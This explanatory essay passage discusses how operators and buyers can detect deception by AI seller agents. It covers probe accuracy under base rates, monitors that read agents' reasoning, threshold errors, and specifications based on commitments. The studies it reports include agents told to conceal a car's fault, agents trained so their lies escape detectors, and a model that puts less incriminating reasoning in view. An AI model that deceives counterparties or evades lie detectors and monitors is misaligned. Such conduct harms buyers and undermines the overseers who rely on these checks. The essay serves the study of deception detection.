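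These results are relevant to the inspection message, but Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect misleading truths such as the message about complaints. Test material for such cases is scarcer. Shi reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that most concentrate on fabrication and few cover omission. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) partly fills this gap with pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 types of deception, including partial truth and concealment. However, the dishonest prompts still instruct the model to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests whether probes trained on instructed deception work when a model deceives without instructions, and the reverse. An operator should run this kind of test before relying on a probe trained only on instructed half-truths.

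### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose that 1% of messages are lies, and that the checker flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are lies and 9,900 are honest. The checker flags 90 lies and 495 honest messages, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = pd/[pd + (1 − p)f]

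where p is the share of messages that are lies, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%:

| Share of messages that are lies | Flags that are right, with 5% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 6% | 53% | 85% |
| 73% | 98% | Over 99% |

The last two rows use rates from *Four Bridges* (2026), which studies a game where one agent has private information about a deadly room. The models' average deception rate was 73%, and individual models ranged from 6% to 100%. A checker that performed very well in this game could still raise mostly false alarms in a market where nearly every seller is honest.

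The same problem affects a test that closely resembles the sale of the valves. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) gave seller agents a used car with a failing transmission and told them not to reveal the fault. A small monitor model read each seller's private reasoning and message, and warned the buyer if the two conflicted. The researchers checked 60 warnings and judged 50 (83%) correct. But every seller had been told to conceal the fault. If half of the messages were deceptive, a deceptive message was five times as likely as an honest one to trigger a warning. If only 1% of messages were deceptive, about 5% of the same monitor's warnings would then be correct.

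False warnings do harm because buyers act on them. In one pairing of models, the monitor raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8% to 41%. This was useful when every seller was hiding a $6,000 repair, but it would prevent good deals if sellers were honest. The accuracy of the warnings ranged from 65% for the smallest seller model, which sometimes failed to keep to its role, to 95% for the largest. Coffey and colleagues did not measure how many deceptions the monitor missed, and they note that it may miss omissions that do not contradict the seller's reasoning.

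A buyer should therefore ask for a checker's detection rate at a false-alarm rate the buyer can tolerate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so checkers with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at strict ones. The best probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues only narrowly beat the strongest text monitor on AUROC. But with false alarms limited to 1%, one of their probes had a detection rate for harmful steps at least 25 percentage points higher than a text monitor's.

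Small errors in setting the threshold can also change how many lies a probe catches. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, but it should have used the average score for each response. After they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. In the example of 10,000 messages, missed lies would rise from 4 to about 27.

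The operator also needs to estimate how common lies are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* forecasts rates of misbehaviour from simulated use and finds that simulations based on public chat data are also informative, so outside researchers could make such estimates without a company's private logs. But an average rate may not suit every seller. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that lies among people are rare and come mostly from a few prolific liars. If sellers' agents follow the same pattern, a flag on a seller with several proven lies is much more likely to be right than a flag on one with a long honest record.

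A flag that is right 15% of the time can justify asking a seller for the inspector's certificate, but not suspending the seller. If a second check has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, 81% of lies will fail both checks, and 77% of the messages that fail both will be lies. Neutral questions and a probe are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because a prompt that changes the agent's belief affects both. The certificate is a better second check because it does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

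### Choosing a definition by access

Which definition to use depends on what the checker can examine. The specification is the rule the seller's agent must follow, and the evidence is what the checker uses to decide whether the agent followed it. The specification and the evidence can come from different definitions.

An operator with the model's weights can copy the agent, change its incentives and read its activations, so it can use a mentalistic specification. This specification forbids the agent from asserting what it does not believe and from choosing true statements in order to mislead. It covers the first three messages in the negotiation. The fourth also requires checking whether the agent could hold the price, because the agent sincerely believed that it could.

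The evidence for this specification is still too weak to prove that any particular message is a lie. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a certain goal. In June 2026, they considered the strong hope far out of reach. The later probes did much better on most of the same model organisms, but neither study trained models to evade the detectors. An operator can use probes to compare versions of its agent and to choose messages to investigate, but it should not treat one high score as proof.

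A probe is no longer reliable evidence that an agent meets a mentalistic specification if the operator has trained the agent against that probe. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies training in which a lie detector sends suspicious responses to a more careful labeller. It measures the share of responses that are deceptive but escape the detector. It explains that a low share can mean either that the model is more honest or that its lies are easier to detect. A low number of flags is even more ambiguous, because an agent that has learned to evade the detector also triggers few. The operator should keep a separate detector out of training and use it only for audits.

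An operator with only an interface to the model can still control the agent's prompt and tools, keep its logs and run copies of it. The operator should write the specification as commitments, which it can check even if the provider replaces the model. If the agent breaches one, neutral questions and tests with different incentives can help show whether the breach was dishonest. The agent's written reasoning may also help if the provider reveals it, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

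Commitments can conflict with a requirement to be sincere. Suppose the inspectors issue a certificate for batch 8, but test readings leave the agent with a credence of 0.1 that the batch meets the standard. If the agreement requires the agent to repeat the certified result as its own assertion, the agent must either break the agreement or assert something it believes is false. The agreement should instead require the agent to report what the certificate records, so that the agent can add that the readings suggest a fault.

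The buyer in the invented negotiation has access to its own agent and public records, but sees only the seller's messages, so it should use commitments as the specification. It can then establish that the seller made a false report about batch 7, but not that the seller lied. Requiring signed messages would help to prove who sent them, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, points out that signatures and account credentials do not establish an agent's capabilities or authority. A signed promise to hold the price might still not be feasible. A seller can create several identities, so a clean record on a new account is weak evidence of honesty. The buyer could ask new sellers for a deposit that covers broken commitments.

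The buyer can rerun its own agent to inform its own decisions. The rerun shows that the message about complaints made the agent overestimate the number of customers, so the agent can ask for that number and get a statement the seller can be held to. But the buyer should not expect a seller to accept these results as the specification, because the buyer could make its agent gullible and then accuse the seller of deceiving it.

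A behavioural specification can also leave an honest seller with no permissible option if the buyer's agent infers the opposite of what it hears, like the distrustful Ivan in the car sale. If the seller admitted that batch 7 failed, the buyer's agent would infer that it passed, so the admission would break a rule against moving listeners away from the truth. Lying would break a rule requiring sincerity, and staying silent would break a commitment to disclose test results.

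Listeners sometimes reject honest warnings. In *Four Bridges*, when the informed agent disclosed what it knew, the share of games in which another agent entered the deadly room fell only from 95% to 81%. Agents that challenged the warning entered about twice as often as those that did not. If two firms want a behavioural rule, they should measure a message's effect on a standard listener that both have approved and that has an ordinary level of trust and no memory of either firm.
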